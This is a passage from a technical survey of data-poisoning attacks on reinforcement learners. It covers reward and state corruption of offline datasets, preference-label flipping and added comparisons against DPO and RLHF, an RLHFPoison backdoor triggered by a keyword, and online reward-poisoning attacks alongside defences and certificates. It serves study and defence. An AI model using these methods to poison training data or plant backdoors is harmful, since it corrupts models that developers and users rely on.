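Here δ_i is the change to record i, and I_i is its influence score, the rate at which the final estimate changes with that record. The attacker calculates the scores once, then alters the highest-scoring records in the most damaging direction. In the experiments, the attacker knew the data, the policy and the evaluation method. Corrupting 3% to 5% of the observed states produced an error of more than 340% in an HIV treatment task and more than 100% in Mountain Car, a standard control problem.

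Calculating influence scores for a deep network takes too much computation. It requires inverting a matrix of second derivatives with one row and one column per weight, which has a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. Attackers instead use methods that need less computation to find the most influential records.

### Making good policies look bad

In *Universal Black-Box Reward Poisoning Attack against Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), Xu, Gumaste and Singh studied an attacker that reads the whole dataset and changes only rewards, with limits on the size of each change and on the total. The attacker does not know the environment's dynamics or the learner's algorithm or network. It assumes that the learner is pessimistic, meaning that it avoids behaviour the dataset does not cover and finds a policy nearly as good as the best one the dataset covers. Many modern offline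 algorithms are pessimistic because an offline learner cannot try an unfamiliar action before relying on it.

Pessimism makes the attack harder. If the dataset contains an expert's actions, they stay there whatever happens to the rewards, and the attacker can only change which of the recorded behaviours looks best. Let Ĵ be a policy's total reward under the false rewards, and let δ be the most by which the learner may fall short of the best covered policy. The attack is certain to succeed if some bad policy π₁ satisfies

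$$\hat J(\pi_1)\ >\ \hat J(\pi_2)+\delta\quad\text{for every good policy }\pi_2\text{ that the data cover}$$

If a good policy earns 100 points under the true rewards, the bad one earns 20 and δ is 5, the false rewards have to change the difference between their scores by more than 85 points.

In Xu and colleagues' policy contrast attack, the attacker finds a bad policy by reversing the sign of every reward and training its own learner on the result. It then trains several more times to collect a set of good policies. The attacker raises the reward in records where the action resembles the bad policy's choice and substitutes a low reward where it resembles a good policy's choice. Xu and colleagues found that making only one of these two reward changes was much less effective.

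They tested the policy contrast attack on D4RL, a public benchmark of recorded behaviour from simulated robots that run, hop or walk. The attacker could change the rewards only as much as reversing a random 30% of them would. Across six pairings of a dataset with a learning algorithm, the attack lowered the combined score by 32%, compared with 15% for the random reversal. The individual losses ranged from 11% to 64%. On two of the datasets, attacks adapted from online learning did more damage. One such attack reduced a score of 44.3 to 1.7, while the policy contrast attack reduced it only to 37.8.

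Xu and colleagues also reversed every reward to see how far the scores could fall. A learner trained on walking data from a single mediocre policy still scored 67.7, compared with 81.8 on clean data. The score of another learner, trained on data from many stages of a policy's training, dropped from 80.2 to −0.2. The two learners used different algorithms, so the data may not explain the whole difference. But the results fit the idea that an attacker who changes only rewards can lead a pessimistic learner only to behaviour already in the data.

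### Removing rare behaviour from the data

An attacker who can edit states and actions can also change which behaviour the dataset covers. Zhou, Man and colleagues (2025), in *Collapsing Sequence-Level Data-Policy Coverage via Poisoning Attack in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, published such an attack in June 2025. They measure poor coverage by comparing how often a policy takes an action in a state with how often that pair appears in the data:

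$$C=\max_{s,a}\ \frac{d^{\pi}(s,a)}{\mu(s,a)}$$

The ratio is the policy's frequency divided by the dataset's. If a policy makes a certain turn in 2% of its steps and that turn is 1% of the data, the ratio is 2. For a sequence of five steps, the ratio can reach C⁵, which is 32 when C is 2. The upper bound on the learner's error grows in proportion to this ratio. A higher bound allows larger errors but does not prove that they occur, so the evidence for the attack comes from the experiments.

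The attacker groups similar state-action pairs into a few clusters, then describes each short sequence by the pattern of clusters it passes through. It merges repeats, so a long stretch of straight driving followed by a turn becomes "straight, turn". It then counts how often each pattern occurs, makes small random changes to the sequences with the rarest patterns, and keeps the changes that turn those patterns into the most common ones.

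Zhou and colleagues study an attacker who supplies data but knows neither the dynamics nor the learner's algorithm. The attacker alters 1% of the dataset, keeping each change below 5% of the largest number in the altered state or action. In tests of four learning algorithms on three simulated robots and the CARLA driving simulator, scores fell by 83% on average. They fell by 90% when the attacker first trained its own agent and clustered the features that the agent's network had learned. On the walking task, an attacker with access to 1% of the data cut one learner's score by 70%, compared with 86% for an attacker with access to all of it.

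Disturbing rare sequences did more harm than disturbing random ones or those with the highest Q-values. Zhou and colleagues suggest that common behaviour appears so often that the learner can still pick it up from the untouched copies. Deleting the rare sequences did less harm than turning them into common ones. The evidence that the damage depends on attacking consecutive steps is weaker. Altering five consecutive steps reduced the score by 85%, and altering five scattered ones reduced it by 83%.

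### Spending the budget on surprising records

Qiu, Zhao and Li (2025), in *Optimal Perturbation Budget Allocation for Data Poisoning in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, choose records by how much they surprise the learner. Their measure is the temporal-difference error, which compares the learner's current Q-value with the value that a record implies:

$$\delta=r+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')-Q(s,a)$$

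Suppose the vacuum cleaner currently values docking on a low battery at 1 and the full-battery state at 8. A record of docking implies a value of 0 + 0.5 × 8 = 4, so the error is 3. In Qiu and colleagues' approximation, a record's influence is proportional to the size of this error.

Earlier attacks usually set the same limit on every record's change. Qiu and colleagues, in December 2025, instead limited the sum of the squared changes over the whole dataset. If e_i is the size of the change to record i and B is the budget, the attacker solves

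$$\max_{e}\ \sum_i|\delta_i|\,e_i\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_i e_i^2\le B$$

The best solution makes each change proportional to the record's error. With errors of 1 and 7 and a budget of 50, changes of 1 and 7 give a total of 50, while two equal changes of 5 give 40. This allocation is optimal only for the simplified objective, which leaves out the second derivatives and treats every record's gradient as about equally large.

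The attacker needs the full dataset and a Q-network trained on it. Qiu and colleagues report results for the D4RL walking task, with settings that range from changing 1% of the records by 0.5 to changing 10% by 0.05. In the first setting, the score of conservative Q-learning (CQL), a widely used pessimistic algorithm, fell by 82%, from 3,718 to 681. Simpler attacks show where the damage comes from:

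| Attack on CQL | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 3,718 |
| Random noise on random records | 3,152 |
| Harmful changes to random records | 2,129 |
| Harmful changes of equal size to high-error records | 929 |
| Harmful changes in proportion to the error | 681 |

Most of the damage comes from choosing a harmful direction and the right records. Dividing the budget in proportion to the error adds less, and in one of the seven CQL settings dividing it equally did more harm. The choice of learning algorithm also matters, since implicit Q-learning (IQL) never lost more than 33% of its score.

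Zhou and colleagues and Qiu and colleagues both found that a small part of the data has a large effect on what a deep learner learns. The influential records they found may overlap, since a learner probably predicts rare situations badly. But the two papers disagree about how much damage small changes can do. In Qiu and colleagues' test, changing 10% of the records by 0.05 lowered CQL's score by only 28%, whereas Zhou and colleagues report a loss of 86% from smaller changes to 1% of the data. This gap is large, though the datasets and the scaling of the changes may differ.

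Zhou and colleagues' attack also reduced the scores of behaviour cloning, which imitates the dataset, by 67% to 89%. This result is especially surprising because the attack left 99% of the dataset unchanged. Other researchers would need to reproduce it before anyone relied on it.

Both papers describe their attacks as stealthy. Zhou and colleagues ran an anomaly detector, which did about equally badly on clean and poisoned data. Qiu and colleagues report no detection experiment.

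### Learning from comparisons

Developers use preference data, in which people mark the better of two answers, to train language models in two main ways. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the developer usually fits a reward model to these marks and then trains the language model to earn high rewards from it. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly to make the preferred answers more likely. Both methods usually keep the new policy close to a reference policy, the model as it was before this stage of training.

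In *RLHFPoison* (2024), flipping some of the preference labels made language models write longer answers, which take more compute, without weakening their safety training. The same technique also created a backdoor that made answers longer when the question contained a trigger word.

### Why one flipped label has a constant effect

Yang and colleagues analysed label flips against DPO for log-linear policies, where the probability of an answer is proportional to the exponential of a weighted sum of its features. Let v be the features of the preferred answer minus those of the rejected one. Let p be the probability, according to the current model, that a person would prefer the first answer. DPO has a constant β (beta) that controls how closely the policy stays to the reference. The pair's contribution to the gradient, which tells the learner how to adjust its weights, is

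$$-\beta(1-p)\,v\ \text{ with the original label,}\qquad \beta p\,v\ \text{ with the flipped label}$$

If p is 0.9, the gradients before and after the flip are −0.1βv and 0.9βv. If p is 0.5, they are −0.5βv and 0.5βv. The difference is βv in both cases. The current weights affect each gradient only through p, which cancels when one gradient is subtracted from the other, so the attacker can calculate the effect of every flip before training begins.

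Training ends at the weights where the total gradient is zero. Let g be the gradient of the clean data's loss at the weights the attacker wants. The attacker needs a set of flips F whose effects cancel it:

$$\sum_{i\in F}\beta v_i=-g$$

Ma and colleagues' attacker can change a reward by any amount, but a label can only be flipped or left as it is, so this problem is not convex. Some targets cannot be reached by any set of flips, and deciding whether a suitable set exists is NP-hard in general. Yang and colleagues offer two search methods. One treats the problem as finding a nearby point in a lattice, a regular grid of points in many dimensions. The other greedily flips one label at a time, choosing the one whose effect aligns best with the remaining gap.

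The constant effect also gives a minimum number of flips. Each answer's features form a vector of length at most 1, so v has length at most 2 and one flip shifts the gradient by at most 2β. The attacker therefore needs at least

$$|F|\ \ge\ \frac{\|g\|}{2\beta}$$

flips. If β is 0.1 and g has length 20, that is 100 flips. Since g is a sum over the whole dataset, it tends to grow with the number of records. A larger dataset then requires more flips, but not necessarily a larger share of flipped labels.

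### Certificates that rule out small attacks

A sharper version of this argument proves that no attack with K flips can reach a given target. It uses the length L of the largest single shift and the coherence c, which measures how closely the two most similar shifts line up, from 0 for right angles to 1 for the same or opposite directions. If the attacker will accept a remaining gap of at most ε, no set of K flips succeeds when

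$$(\|g\|-\varepsilon)^2\ >\ L^2\big(K+c\,K(K-1)\big)$$

Suppose L is 1 and the attacker can flip ten labels. The sum of the shifts has length at most √10, or about 3.2, if they are all at right angles to each other, and can reach 10 if they all point the same way. With a coherence of 0.2, the limit is √28, or about 5.3, so ten flips cannot reach any target that requires a larger shift. A second certificate replaces the right-hand side with K times the square of the largest factor by which the matrix of shifts can stretch any vector.

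A target that fails both tests may still be unreachable. The certificates also depend on g, so to use them a defender must choose a particular target and know the clean labels.

Yang and colleagues tested the search methods on small samples from Stanford Human Preferences, a public dataset of comparisons. They chose a set of labels to flip, calculated the gradient shift those flips would cause, and used each method to search for flips that produce the same shift. With 50 pairs and seven flips, both methods recovered the exact set. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method about 0.00014 seconds. The policy trained on the flipped labels was about 19 times as far from the clean policy as from the target. They also ran the greedy method on 401 pairs with ten flips, and it worked better on pairs chosen for low coherence.

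These tests guarantee that a solution exists, so they show that the attacker can find it, but not that a target chosen because it is harmful would be reachable. The attacker also has to know the features that the learner uses. For policies that are not log-linear, the effect of a flip generally depends on the current weights, so the attacker cannot calculate it once and reuse the result.

### Adding new comparisons

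*Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who adds new pairs without changing the existing labels. This attacker knows the environment and can write a pair of answers with any desired difference in features, so it can push the learner directly towards the target. An attacker who flips labels can use only the pairs already in the dataset. But adding a pair has less effect than flipping the label of a pair with the same features. The added pair contributes only β(1 − p)v, which shrinks as the model assigns more probability to the added label, whereas a flip also removes the original label's push in the other direction.

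Yang and colleagues describe Nika and colleagues' result as proof that the attacker must add a number of pairs proportional to the size of the clean dataset. In fact it is an upper bound, so that many pairs are enough but may not be necessary. The lower bound for DPO behaves differently:

$$\text{added pairs}\ \ge\ 2\left\lceil\frac{\lambda}{2\xi}\,D^2\right\rceil-\bar n$$

Here D is the distance between the target and reference weights minus a tolerance, λ (lambda) is the strength of the pull towards the reference, ξ (xi) is a constant of about 0.28, and n̄ is the number of clean pairs. If λ is 1 and D is 5, the attacker needs at least 90 poisoned pairs when there are no clean data. With 90 or more clean pairs, the bound is zero or negative, so any number of poisoned pairs satisfies it. The attacker may need few or none if the clean pairs already favour the target, but far more if they favour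 other behaviour.

Nika and colleagues also compared DPO with RLHF that uses a reward model. Their bounds suggest that DPO becomes relatively harder to poison as the target moves further from the reference policy, because its training objective pulls the weights back towards the reference. They did not test this by attacking a language model. The most efficient attacks in their theory add many identical pairs, which a simple check for duplicates would find.

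### Training without the most influential pairs

Defenders can also use the constant effect of a flip. *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, October 2026) proposes removing the K pairs whose labels would have the largest effect if flipped. The size of that effect is β times the length of v, whichever answer is labeled as preferred, so the defender can rank the pairs correctly from poisoned data without knowing which labels are false. A softer version keeps these pairs but gives them less weight.

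If the attacker flips at most K of N labels, the gradient differs from its clean value by at most

$$\text{bias from removing pairs}\ +\ \frac{K}{N-K}\,s$$

where s is the largest effect among the remaining pairs. The first term is the price of discarding data, most of which may be clean.

The tests used 160,000 training pairs from Stanford Human Preferences, with 30% of the labels flipped. They measured each model's divergence from a model trained on clean data, where zero is a perfect match. When the attacker flipped the most influential pairs, ordinary DPO had a divergence of 0.155, the softer defence 0.064 and full removal 0.018. This attack suits the defence unusually well, because if the attacker flips exactly the K most influential pairs, the defender removes every false label.

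The greedy attack from the earlier paper, which chooses flips to reach a target, was harder to stop. Removal combined with a stronger pull towards the reference policy gave a divergence of 0.118, compared with 0.130 for the stronger pull alone. The defender also needs an upper limit on the number of flips. If the limit is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, the learner loses more clean data than necessary. At small attack budgets, the defence can do more harm than it prevents.

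*Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback* (Mandal, Nika and colleagues, 2025) gives guarantees against a broader attack, in which the attacker corrupts a fixed fraction of the preference pairs by flipping labels or altering the features of the recorded behaviour.

### Intercepting judgements during training

In online RLHF, people judge the agent's behaviour while it is still learning. *Human Feedback Attack on Online RLHF* (Yang, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) studies an attacker who intercepts those judgements. The agent produces a trajectory, a complete sequence of states and actions, and a person compares it several times with a fixed reference trajectory. The system converts the results into an estimated reward, and an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm learns from it.

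The attacker checks whether every action in the trajectory matches the target policy. If so, it passes on the person's answers unchanged. If not, it replaces them with random answers, drawn with the probabilities that would apply if the trajectory's reward were zero. The learner therefore receives feedback that reflects the true reward for trajectories that follow the target policy and a reward of zero for all others.

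This check requires only the trajectory and the target policy, so the attacker does not need to know the dynamics, but it must know the value of the reference trajectory to set the odds. If the reference trajectory departs from the target policy, the attack works only when that trajectory's true reward is zero. Each random answer is then equally likely to go either way, so about half of them match the person's answers, and the attack cost counts only those that differ.

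Yang and colleagues proved that the target policy is optimal under these false rewards, and that a learner with suitable guarantees will, with high probability, learn a policy that is nearly optimal under those rewards. As the learner settles on the target policy, the attacker has fewer answers to replace.

The attack lowers the value of the alternatives without raising the value of the target policy. If the target's trajectories get zero reward, they only tie with the others, so the learner need not prefer them. The attacker can therefore make the learner adopt a mediocre policy, but cannot count on making it adopt the worst one.

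Yang and colleagues' defence raises the learner's reward estimates by an amount that depends on how many answers the attacker could have changed, so the learner keeps trying behaviour that false judgements may have made look bad. As with removing influential pairs, the defender must know a limit on the attacker's budget in advance.

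## How would an attacker steer an online learner if it knew the environment?

An attacker who knows the rewards and dynamics can calculate in advance how much to subtract from the reward for each unwanted action. A learner whose regret grows slowly soon stops taking those actions, so the average amount the attacker subtracts per step falls towards zero. An attacker who can also read the learner's Q-values can adjust the reward changes during training, and in some environments this makes the learner adopt the target policy far sooner.

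### Leaving the target actions alone

The best attack on a fixed dataset can be a poor attack on an online learner. In the two-state example, the best attack on the dataset swaps the rewards for staying and moving. Online, a learner that has adopted the target policy always moves, so the attacker would have to change the reward by 1 point at every step for as long as training lasts.

Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) therefore leave the rewards for target actions unchanged and lower the others, so the attacker alters a reward only when the learner departs from the target policy. In the two-state example, moving still earns 0 and the reward for staying drops from 1 to −1, which gives the same margin of 1 between the Q-values. In a dataset, this would be a larger change, with an order-2 norm of about 2.8 instead of 2, but an online attacker has to make it less and less often as the learner adopts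 the target policy.

### The size of each reduction

A policy's score is its average reward per step, and the attacker wants the target policy to outscore every other policy by a margin ε. With 20 states and 5 actions, there are about 95 trillion other policies, but the attacker needs to check only the 80 neighbours that differ from the target in a single state. If the target beats all its neighbours, it is the best policy. Then, for any policy that differs from it in several states, switching at least one of those states back to the target action doesn't lower the score. Repeating this leads to a neighbour that scores at least as well as the original policy, and the target beats that neighbour by ε.

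The smallest sufficient reduction for a non-target action a in state s is

$$\Delta(s,a)=\max\left\{0,\ Q^{\dagger}(s,a)-V^{\dagger}(s)+\frac{\varepsilon}{\mu_{s,a}}\right\}$$

Q†(s,a) is the value of taking action a once and then following the target policy, and V†(s) is the value of following the target policy from the start. The difference Q†(s,a) − V†(s) is what the learner gains by departing from the target policy once. If the departure already loses enough value, the formula gives zero and the attacker leaves that reward unchanged.

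The last term provides the margin. The neighbour that takes action a in state s spends a share μ of its time in s, and the reduction affects it only during that time. If the neighbour is in s on one step in 20, lowering its average reward by ε requires a reduction of 20ε. The share μ is small when action a leads to a state from which the target policy takes a long time to return to s.

The formula is this simple because the target policy never takes the actions whose rewards the attacker lowers. The policy's values therefore stay the same, and the attacker can calculate each reduction separately. The formula is also the same whichever norm the attacker uses to measure the size of the attack. Any larger reduction works too, which helps an attacker who has to guess.

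### Two definitions of return

For a learner that discounts future rewards, the margin depends on how one defines a policy's return. In *Policy Teaching in Reinforcement Learning via Environment Poisoning Attacks*, an extended version of the same work, Rakhsha, Radanovic and colleagues (2020) in effect multiply the total discounted reward by 1 − γ, so a policy that earns 1 point at every step has a score of 1. They scale the share of time in each state in the same way, and the formula gives a margin of exactly ε.

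Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) write the formula with the scaled share of time but define return as the unscaled total, so under their definitions the margin is ε/(1 − γ).

The two-state example shows the difference. Suppose the learner is equally likely to start in either state, γ is 0.9 and ε is 0.95. Always moving is worth 0, and staying once is worth 1, so the learner gains 1 from a departure. The neighbour that stays in A and moves in B spends all its discounted time in A if it starts there, and nine tenths of it if it starts in B. Its share is 0.95, and the reduction is

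$$1-0+\frac{0.95}{0.95}=2$$

Staying now earns −1. The neighbour's total is −10 if it starts in A and −9 if it starts in B, or −9.5 on average, while the target policy's total is 0. The margin is therefore 9.5 in unscaled reward and 0.95 after multiplying by 1 − γ. An attacker who wanted an unscaled margin of only 0.95 could reduce the reward for staying by 1.1 instead of 2.

The attack still works under the 2021 definitions, but it changes the rewards more than necessary. A proof in the same paper uses a return of ½ for a policy that earns ½ at every step. This fits the scaled definition, so the error is probably in the printed definition of return.

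### Why the average cost vanishes

After the attack on the two-state example, moving earns 0 and staying earns −1. For a learner that maximises its average reward per step, each decision to stay adds exactly 1 point to its regret and requires the attacker to change the reward by 2 points. If regret equals the square root of the number of steps, the learner stays 100 times in the first 10,000 steps, and the attacker changes rewards by a total of 200 points, or 0.02 per step. After a million steps, the learner has stayed 1,000 times and the total change is 2,000 points, or 0.002 per step. Swapping the rewards would have required a total change of nearly a million points.

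Rakhsha and colleagues prove a general version for environments in which every policy keeps visiting every state:

$$\text{expected departures}\ \le\ \frac{\mu_{\max}}{\varepsilon}\left(\text{expected regret}+2\max_s|V^{\dagger}(s)|\right)$$

Here μ_max is the largest share of time any neighbour spends in the state where it differs from the target. The last term is a constant that allows for the learner starting or finishing in an unusually good or bad state. The attacker's total cost is at most the number of departures times the largest reduction. If regret grows more slowly than the number of steps, both the share of departures and the average cost tend to zero.

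A smaller margin can increase the total amount by which the attacker must change the rewards. With ε at 0.1 in the two-state example, staying would earn −0.1, and the attacker would change the reward by only 1.1 points per departure. But a learner with 100 points of regret could then make 1,000 departures, bringing the total change to 1,100 points instead of 200.

The proof also needs the attacker's changes to be fixed for each state and action. The learner then faces an ordinary MDP with different rewards, and its regret guarantee still applies.

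In the experiments, the attacker used a margin of 0.1 and did not know the learner's algorithm. The first environment had four states. The actions left and right worked 90% of the time and otherwise sent the learner to a random state. The target policy was always to go right. Against UCRL, an algorithm with a regret guarantee, the attacker made the learner follow the target policy, and the average attack cost kept falling. When the attacker could also change the rewards for target actions, the total attack cost rose in proportion to time. The results showed the same pattern in a second environment with nine states.

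In the extended paper, Rakhsha and colleagues also attacked a learner that never stops exploring. The learner used Q-learning, a standard algorithm, with a constant rate of random exploration. The average cost levelled off instead of falling to zero, because the learner's random departures kept adding to it.

### Changing the dynamics instead

An attacker can also leave the rewards unchanged and alter the dynamics so that non-target actions lead more often to a low-value state, but this does not always work. In the two-state example, staying earns 1 point wherever the learner is, so no change to the dynamics can make moving the better policy. In the four-state environment, Rakhsha and colleagues found that dynamics attacks became impossible at margins above 0.85, while reward attacks always had a solution.

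Dynamics attacks are also harder to compute. With 100 states, finding a good one took about 157 seconds, compared with less than a second for the best reward attack. The time fell to 1.2 seconds when the attacker could not change the dynamics of target actions, because the problem is then convex. In the extended paper's attacks on the environment before training, an attacker who could change both rewards and dynamics often needed much smaller changes than one who could change only one of them.

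### How large the changes must be

The reduction formula puts no limit on how far the attacker may lower a reward. Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Adaptive Reward-Poisoning Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, asked what an attacker can do if it may change each reward by at most some amount d. Their learner uses Q-learning. It keeps a table of Q-values, and after each step it updates one entry:

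$$Q(s,a)\ \leftarrow\ (1-\alpha)\,Q(s,a)+\alpha\left(r+\delta+\gamma\max_{a'}Q(s',a')\right)$$

In this equation, α is the learning rate, r is the true reward, and δ is the attacker's change. The learner usually takes the action with the highest Q-value, but with a fixed probability it picks an action at random.

Adding d to every reward forever raises each Q-value by d/(1 − γ), and subtracting d lowers it by the same amount. Zhang and colleagues proved that no other sequence of changes can push the Q-values further in the long run, even if the attacker reacts to everything the learner does. Let G be the largest amount by which the target action's true Q-value falls short of the best action's. The attack must eventually fail if

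$$d<\frac{1-\gamma}{2}\,G$$

and a fixed attack can succeed if

$$d>\frac{1+\gamma}{2}\,G$$

The second result uses the same construction as Ma and colleagues' upper bound on how much an attacker must change a dataset. Both results assume that the learning rate shrinks at a suitable pace.

In the two-state example G is 1, so the attack fails if d is below 0.05 and can succeed if d is above 0.95. Direct calculation shows that a fixed attack needs d to be just above 0.5. For d between 0.05 and 0.5, the two results do not settle whether an attacker that varies its changes over time could succeed.

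Zhang and colleagues suggest that designers could protect a learner by giving the best actions a large advantage over the others. Multiplying every reward by ten would raise both thresholds tenfold, but this protects the learner only if the attacker's limit stays the same.

### Why a fixed attack can be slow

A fixed attack that is certain to succeed may still take a very long time. Zhang and colleagues show this with a row of states that has a goal at the right end. Each move gives a reward of -0.1, and reaching the goal gives a reward of 1. The attacker wants the learner to go right in every state except the leftmost, where it should keep moving left into the wall.

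The attacker can teach the learner to walk into the wall only when the learner is in the leftmost state. But the learner starts at the other end, and the more firmly it adopts the rest of the target policy, the less often it goes left. If it takes a random action on a tenth of its steps, and half of those actions go left, it goes left on one step in 20. It then takes 20 steps on average to get one state to the left of its start, 420 to get two states to the left, and about 8,000 to get three. Each extra state multiplies the time by roughly 19, so it grows exponentially with the length of the row.

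Zhang and colleagues' general result for fixed attacks gives only an upper limit on the delay. The limit grows with the fifth power of the time the learner needs to try every action in every state. That time can be exponential in the number of states, as it is here, but in many environments it is much shorter. In Rakhsha and colleagues' four-state environment, one step in ten sends the learner to a random state, so it soon visits them all. This time also depends on the learner. UCRL, for example, is designed to favor actions it has rarely tried.

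The two groups also measure success differently. Zhang and colleagues count every step on which the learner's Q-values favour a wrong action in any state the attacker cares about, even if the learner is in a different state. Rakhsha and colleagues count only the steps on which the learner takes a wrong action. If a learner always goes right and never sees the leftmost state, every step counts as a failure under the first measure and none does under the second. So the exponential delay is compatible with an average cost that falls to zero.

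### Leading the learner to the right place

An adaptive attacker can first reward the learner for going left, teach it to walk into the wall, and then reward it for going right. A fixed attack cannot do this, because it has to give the same reward for the same action throughout. Zhang and colleagues' fast adaptive attack works as follows:

1. The attacker ranks the states it cares about by their distance from the start, and begins with the farthest.
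2. It writes a temporary policy that takes the quickest route to that state. In the state itself, and in any state it has already dealt with, the temporary policy uses the target action.
3. At each step it changes the reward just enough to make the learner's Q-values agree with the temporary policy in the current state.
4. When the learner prefers the target action in the chosen state, the attacker moves on to the next.

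Starting with the farthest state matters because if the attacker first taught the learner to go right in the second state from the left, the learner would turn back before reaching the leftmost one.

To make the learner prefer an action it has just taken, the attacker adds

$$\delta=\frac{1}{\alpha}\max\left\{0,\ Q_{\text{rival}}-Q_{\text{new}}+\eta\right\}$$

where Q_rival is the highest Q-value among the other actions, Q_new is the value the learner would have stored without the attack, and η (eta) is a small margin. If these are 0.5, 0.2 and 0.06 and the learning rate is 0.9, the attacker adds 0.4 points. If the learner has just taken an unwanted action, the attacker lowers the reward by a similar calculation.

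The attack relies on the learner updating its Q-values quickly. Zhang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.9 in all their tabular experiments. With a rate of 0.01, the same shift in the Q-value would require a change of 36 points instead of 0.4, so their choice makes the attack look easier than it would be against a learner that updates more slowly.

They proved that the attack takes a number of steps polynomial in the number of states on grid worlds, provided that d is large enough never to restrict the attacker and episodes are not too long. The number of states the attacker cares about must also be small, growing no faster than the logarithm of the total. The upper bound includes the factor

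$$\left(\frac{\text{number of actions}}{\text{exploration probability}}\right)^{k}$$

where k is the number of states the attacker cares about. With two actions and an exploration probability of 0.1, each additional state multiplies this factor by 20.

### Experiments, and attacks found by reinforcement learning

For a row of five states, including the goal, Zhang and colleagues calculated that no attack can work in the long run if the limit d is below 0.0069, and that their fixed attack must work if d is above 0.132. In simulations, the fast adaptive attack needed a d of 1, as large as the reward for reaching the goal, to run without restriction. Under the fixed attack with d at 0.2, the learner's Q-values disagreed with the target policy on an average of 9,430 of the first 100,000 steps. Under the adaptive attack with d at 1, they disagreed on an average of 30.4. The larger limit explains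 little of this difference, since even the best fixed attacks the researchers found improved only slightly as d rose.

Zhang and colleagues also trained an attacker with TD3, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm for continuous actions. The attacker observes the learner's state, action, reward, next state and whole table of Q-values, then chooses how much to change the reward. Its loss measures how far the Q-values are from favouring the target policy.

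In four experiments on rows and a grid, TD3 alone never taught the learner all the target actions. Zhang and colleagues think it explored too little to find the states that mattered. TD3 did much better when it started from the fast adaptive attack and learned corrections to it. On the five-state row, this combination cut the steps from 30.4 to 13. On a ten-by-ten grid, it enforced a target policy in about 500 steps, while the fast adaptive attack alone took about 1,000. The fast adaptive attack was inefficient on the grid because it started with the farthest cell, which was in the middle of the path the attacker wanted the learner to follow.

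Adaptive attacks lose their advantage when the attacker can make only small changes. With d at 0.1, the best adaptive attacks were no faster than the best fixed ones. With d at 2, on rows of 3 to 12 states, the time for the best fixed attack grew roughly exponentially with the row's length, while the time for the adaptive attacks grew in proportion to it, which is better than the theory guarantees.

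Zhang and colleagues also tested attacks on a deep Q-network learner that balanced a pole on a cart. To make the problem manageable, they froze all but the last layer of the learner's network. The attacker wanted to make a well-trained learner perform as badly as possible. A simple attack subtracted 1.1 from every reward, turning the usual 1 point per step into a loss of 0.1, so the learner lost less by dropping the pole early. An attack found by TD3 ruined the learner's performance much faster.

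### What the attacker has to know

| Attack | Environment's rewards and dynamics | Learner's algorithm | Learner's Q-values during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed reduction (Rakhsha and colleagues) | Needed | Not needed, if regret grows slowly | Not needed |
| Fixed attack (Zhang and colleagues) | Needed | Must be Q-learning for the guarantee | Not needed |
| Fast adaptive attack | Needed to plan routes | Needed, including the learning rate | Needed |
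| Attack trained with TD3 | Needed, or a simulator | Needed, or a copy to practise on | Needed |

The fixed attacks also require the discount factor if the learner discounts future rewards. The TD3 attacker needs a lot of training. Zhang and colleagues trained each one for five million steps (5,000 episodes of 1,000 steps) to produce attacks that could succeed in as few as 13 steps.

An outsider rarely has any of this. Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) give the example of a seller who posts fake purchases and reviews so that a shopping site will promote a product. The seller does not know how customers will respond to each ranking or which algorithm the site uses. The seller could gradually estimate the rewards and dynamics by watching what the site does and how customers react, but could not read the Q-values on the site's computers.

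## How can an attacker use the learners to explore an environment it does not know?

If many learners train in the same environment, an attacker can use the first few to explore it. The attacker gives them random rewards, which lead any efficient learner to try every action in every state, and records what happens. When the records are precise enough, the attacker reduces the remaining learners' rewards by enough that the attack would work in any environment that fits the records.

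Rakhsha and colleagues (2021) call this attack U2. Rakhsha and colleagues (2020) had listed attackers with less knowledge of the MDP as a subject for future work. The U2 result is purely theoretical, with no experiments in the main text and only proofs in the five appendices.

### A queue of learners

In U2's setting, L learners train one after another in the same environment, for T steps each. They might be personal assistants that separately adapt to similar users. The attacker sees each state, action and real reward, and can replace the reward before the learner receives it. The attacker's cost at each step is the size of the change to the reward, plus a fixed penalty λ if the learner departs from the target policy. This cost is averaged over all L × T steps.

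The attacker does not know the rewards, the dynamics or the learners' algorithms, but it must know the list of states and actions, the discount factor, the chance of starting in each state, the noise level of the rewards and the number of learners. Because the discount factor is part of the learners' goal, "unknown learner" here means only that the learner's algorithm is unknown.

Each learner must take clearly inferior actions on only a small and shrinking share of its steps. By the end of training, it must also find a policy within α of the best one, with a failure probability of at most β. The attacker does not need to know α or β. Rakhsha and colleagues remark that any learner whose regret grows more slowly than T meets both conditions.

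### Coin-flip rewards

During exploration, the attacker replaces every reward with 1 or 0, chosen with equal probability whatever the learner does. The attacker records the real rewards.

All policies are now equally good, but the learner can't establish this from a few tries. Its data would still be consistent with an action being slightly better or worse than the others, so it has to keep trying that action. This solves the problem of the vacuum cleaner that stops docking. Under coin-flip rewards, the cleaner has no evidence that would justify giving up on docking, so the attacker keeps getting new information about a full battery.

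Rakhsha and colleagues prove this intuition by comparing the coin-flip environment with two alternatives. In the two-state example from earlier sections, the learner can stay or move in states A and B. If it is equally likely to start in either state, any policy that stays in A spends at least half of its discounted time there. In one alternative, staying in A gives a reward 52% of the time instead of 50%, so every good policy stays in A, while in the other it gives a reward 48% of the time, so no good policy does. A learner with an accuracy of 0.01 has to get both alternatives right.

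Suppose that β is 0.1%, and that in at least 4% of coin-flip runs the learner rarely tries staying in A. The proof then goes as follows:

1. In at least half of those runs, or 2% of all runs, the learner ends with the same decision about A, either to stay or to move.
2. Leave out the runs with unusually lucky or unlucky coin flips, which make up at most 1% of all runs. At least 1% remain.
3. Because the learner rarely stayed in A, those runs would look much the same in the alternative where its decision is wrong. Each is at least a tenth as likely there.
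4. In that alternative, the learner therefore makes the wrong decision at least 0.1% of the time, which contradicts its guarantee.

The learner must therefore try the action often enough to tell the alternatives apart. With probability at least 1 − δ, the number of times it takes action a in state s is at least

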